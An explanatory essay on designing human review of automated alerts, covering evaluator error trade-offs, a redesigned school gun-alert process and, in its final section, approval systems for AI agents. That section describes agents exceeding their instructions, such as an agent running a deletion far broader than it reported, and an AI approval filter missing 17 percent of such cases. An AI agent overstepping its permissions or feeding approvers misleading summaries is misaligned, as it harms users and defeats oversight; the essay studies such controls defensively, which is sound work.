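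**Which mistake is worse?** Suppose a fraction *p* of reports are true. An evaluator stops a fraction *s* of the false reports, but also wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of the true ones. If acting on a false report does harm *F*, failing to act on a true one does harm *M*, and the delay in acting on a true one does harm *D*, adding the evaluator is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*sF* > *p*[*rM* + (1 − *r*)*D*].

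On a railway line, *D* may be a death, so nobody evaluates the watchman's warning before acting on it. Suppose instead that 10 of every 1,000 alerts from a school's gun detector are real, and that an evaluator stops 95 percent of the false alerts but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the real ones. She prevents about 940 needless police responses per 1,000 alerts and misses a real gun about once in every 2,000. Ignoring the delay, she does more good than harm unless missing a gun is more than about 1,900 times as bad as sending armed police to an innocent student. Some people would say that it is, because a missed gun can lead to a massacre. If she wrongly rejected only 1 percent of real alerts, that threshold would rise to about 9,400, so training her to recognise real guns may matter more than training her to dismiss false alerts faster.

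Separation is more useful when the second person can get separate evidence, such as by looking through another camera, phoning a witness or asking the customer. If she only looks at the same blurred image, she adds delay and may well repeat the first person's mistake.

| Case | Time available | Can people undo the action? | Separate evidence in time? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit collision warning | 15 to 35 seconds | Usually, by returning to the assigned height | Only a slower radar | Join |
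| Train approaching a track gang | As little as 15 seconds | Yes | No | Join |
| Suspicious bank payment | Minutes to hours | A hold, yes; a transfer, often not | Yes, from the customer | Join for the hold, separate for the transfer |
| Gun alert at a school | Unknown, possibly under a minute | Not if officers shoot | Often, from cameras or staff | Separate, with short time limits |
| Dismissal based on a software score | Days | Only partly | Yes, from colleagues and records | Separate |

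### Stop alone, start with approval

A useful general rule is that the perceiver can stop an activity alone, but someone else must approve starting a harmful one. The attendant outside a tank can order everybody out without asking, because a needless evacuation wastes some working time. A software alert shouldn't be enough to send in armed officers, because a mistake could kill someone. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee report a safety concern and request a suspension of testing. This is weaker than a right to stop testing, because someone else can refuse the request.

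This rule works only if stopping is safe, and sometimes it isn't. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash, and freezing a bank account can leave a family without money for food. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state in advance, such as flying level, slowing down or holding only the suspicious payment. The perceiver may put the system into that state without approval, but someone else must approve leaving it.

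How the organisation describes the action also matters. A principal who calls the police about a gun alert may think of the call as stopping a danger, but it also starts an armed response.

### What helps an evaluator disagree

An evaluator needs to see the raw evidence, such as the whole video and not only a cropped image with a box around the supposed gun. In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false missile warnings by checking with the sensor sites. Reading raw evidence takes time and some skill, and people don't always use the evidence they have. The students in Skitka's simulator had accurate gauges but still followed most of the wrong instructions.

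She can also *record her own judgement first*. Forensic scientists call one version of this sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene, writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, after a computer search returned his print as a possible match. A Justice Department review found that the examiners had begun to see features of his clear print in the blurred one.

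In a 2011 study, Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave 17 DNA analysts the evidence from a rape case without its context. The original laboratory had concluded that a particular man could have contributed to the sample. One analyst agreed, 12 excluded him, and four found the evidence inconclusive. The study used one difficult sample and didn't randomly vary what analysts knew, but it suggests that context affects expert judgement. There is less direct evidence that sequential unmasking makes real casework more accurate. It also takes longer, and laboratories need someone other than the examiner to hold back the contextual information.

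Committing first has a similar effect on people who use AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one in which they made their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Committing first therefore makes a reviewer more independent, which improves her decisions only if her own judgement is good enough.

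Checking *a sample of unflagged cases* is the most direct way to find misses. When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, American lawyers read a random sample of those it rejected. If staff check 300 unflagged cases and find no misses, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged cases are misses. There could still be nearly 100 misses among the 9,891 unflagged cases in the earlier example. Staff would need roughly 3,000 checks to rule out more than about 10 misses, or fewer if misses are concentrated just below the threshold and staff focus on those cases.

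*Planted test cases* measure whether a reviewer is paying attention, and may also help her pay attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Planted cases make targets more common, but they take up reviewers' time and may encourage false alarms.

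An *override record* shows who disagreed with the machine and why. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about half of the medication alerts they received, and that about half of the overrides in a reviewed sample were appropriate, so the reasons for overrides matter more than the rate. Giving reasons takes time, so the form should require them whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the machine. Otherwise, agreeing would be quicker.

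Finally, *a correction has to reach everyone who received the alert*. Hospital laboratories address part of this problem by asking whoever takes an urgent result over the phone to read it back. In a 2004 study by Barenfanger and colleagues, read-backs caught errors in 3.5 percent of 822 calls. Reading back a message takes seconds, but finding everyone who has heard a false alert can take much longer, so it helps to alert fewer people in the first place.

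### A school gun alert, step by step

At Kenwood High School, the principal called for help without knowing that trained staff had already cancelled the alert. A redesigned process could give each alert a number and keep its status in one place that both the school system and the police use.

| Role | Who | What they do | If they don't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiver | Camera software | Sends the video, location and alert number to the central safety office, and to nobody else | The office gets an alarm if the connection fails |
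| Evaluator | Trained reviewer | Watches the video without seeing the software's box or score, then records "gun", "no gun" or "can't tell" | After 20 seconds the alert goes to a second reviewer, and after 40 to a police dispatcher as an unreviewed image |
| Authoriser | Shift supervisor | Checks another camera or phones an adult nearby, then approves or refuses a police response | After 20 seconds, a reviewer who recorded "gun" may call the police alone |
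| Actor | Police officers | Receive the video and the reviewer's description, and look again from a safe distance before confronting anyone | The dispatcher keeps trying until they acknowledge |

The reviewer can immediately lock the school's outer doors if people can still get out, but needs the supervisor's approval to unlock them. If the reviewer records "can't tell", the supervisor looks for better evidence and decides. If the reviewer sees no gun, the alert ends unless someone has new information.

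The two timeouts work differently because people know different things at each stage. Before anyone has looked, only about one alert in a hundred is real, so if the reviewer doesn't respond, the image should go to another person and armed officers should not be sent. With the error rates used above, the reviewer would pass on about 59 of 1,000 alerts, of which 9 or 10 would be real. An independent supervisor with the same error rates would narrow these to about 9 real guns and 2 or 3 false alarms. Her check is valuable, but once a trained person has reported a gun, waiting indefinitely for a second opinion is too dangerous. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer is a gate, while the supervisor becomes a switch after 20 seconds.

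Cancelling an alert changes the status of its number and replaces its image with a large "cancelled" notice on every screen showing it. Everyone who received the alert must acknowledge the cancellation, and the supervisor phones anyone who hasn't done so within 30 seconds. Officers on their way read the cancellation back by radio. If somebody calls the police about a camera alert, the dispatcher looks up its number before sending anyone. A report from a principal who has personally seen a gun counts as new, so an earlier cancellation doesn't block it.

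Under this design, the Kenwood principal wouldn't have received the alert. If the principal had heard about it and called, the dispatcher would have seen that staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier. But a principal would hear about a real gun later, although the reviewer could notify the school as soon as she recorded one.

Keeping a reviewer and a supervisor on duty for 16 hours a day would take 224 staff hours a week, or nearly six full-time jobs before holidays and training. A school system could share the office with neighbouring systems to reduce the cost. After telling the police, it could test the process by having staff carry a replica gun past the cameras in an empty building. Nobody has tested this exact design, so the time limits are starting points to adjust after such tests.

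### When an AI agent asks for approval

An AI agent can perform all four roles. It might notice that a customer database contains duplicates, judge which ones to remove, decide to go ahead, and delete them. A company that wants a person to authorise the deletion has to decide what she will see and what the agent can do without her.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving approvals out of individual applications and into a shared system. An agent sends the system a request describing the task, the proposed action and the agent's confidence. The system finds the right person, contacts her and returns her answer. A company can then apply the same approval thresholds and record-keeping to all its agents. The paper is a design proposal and doesn't settle whether people would make better decisions with this system.

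Even when the approval system is separate from the agent, the approver still relies on the agent for information if the agent writes the request. Suppose the agent asks to delete 312 duplicate customer records, but its command would mistakenly delete 3,120, including some that aren't duplicates. An approver who sees only the agent's summary will probably agree. To catch the error, she needs to see a count and a sample of the affected records, taken directly from the database. For a payment, she could check the recipient and amount in the bank's system, and for an email, she could read the actual message and the list of addresses.

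The agent must also be unable to act without her approval. The approval system can hold the password or key for deleting records and use it only for the exact command she approved. If the agent changes the command, it has to ask again. The agent shouldn't decide which actions need approval, because if it wrongly judged a deletion harmless, it wouldn't ask. The company can list in advance the actions that need approval, such as deleting data, spending money or sending messages outside the company, and have the system block them by default.

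The same four questions help decide what belongs on the list. An agent can usually edit a draft without asking, because people can restore the old version. It should wait for approval before deleting the only copy of a file, and treat silence as refusal. When someone cancels a task, the system should withdraw the permissions granted for that task and tell any other agents working on it.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, but so many requests give people little reason to keep reading closely. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the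 agent more often, so at least some of them had switched from approving each step to watching it work.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a company can safely automate them. It may also mean that the approver has stopped reading the requests. Before removing the approval step, the company could plant harmful requests, with the actions disabled, and count how many the approver refuses.

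Anthropic responded to the high approval rate by letting a second AI model approve routine actions. That model receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In the company's own test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the model failed to stop 17 percent. A company that uses such a filter can give its staff fewer requests and more time for each, but they won't see the harmful actions the filter approves unless someone also reviews a sample of approved actions.
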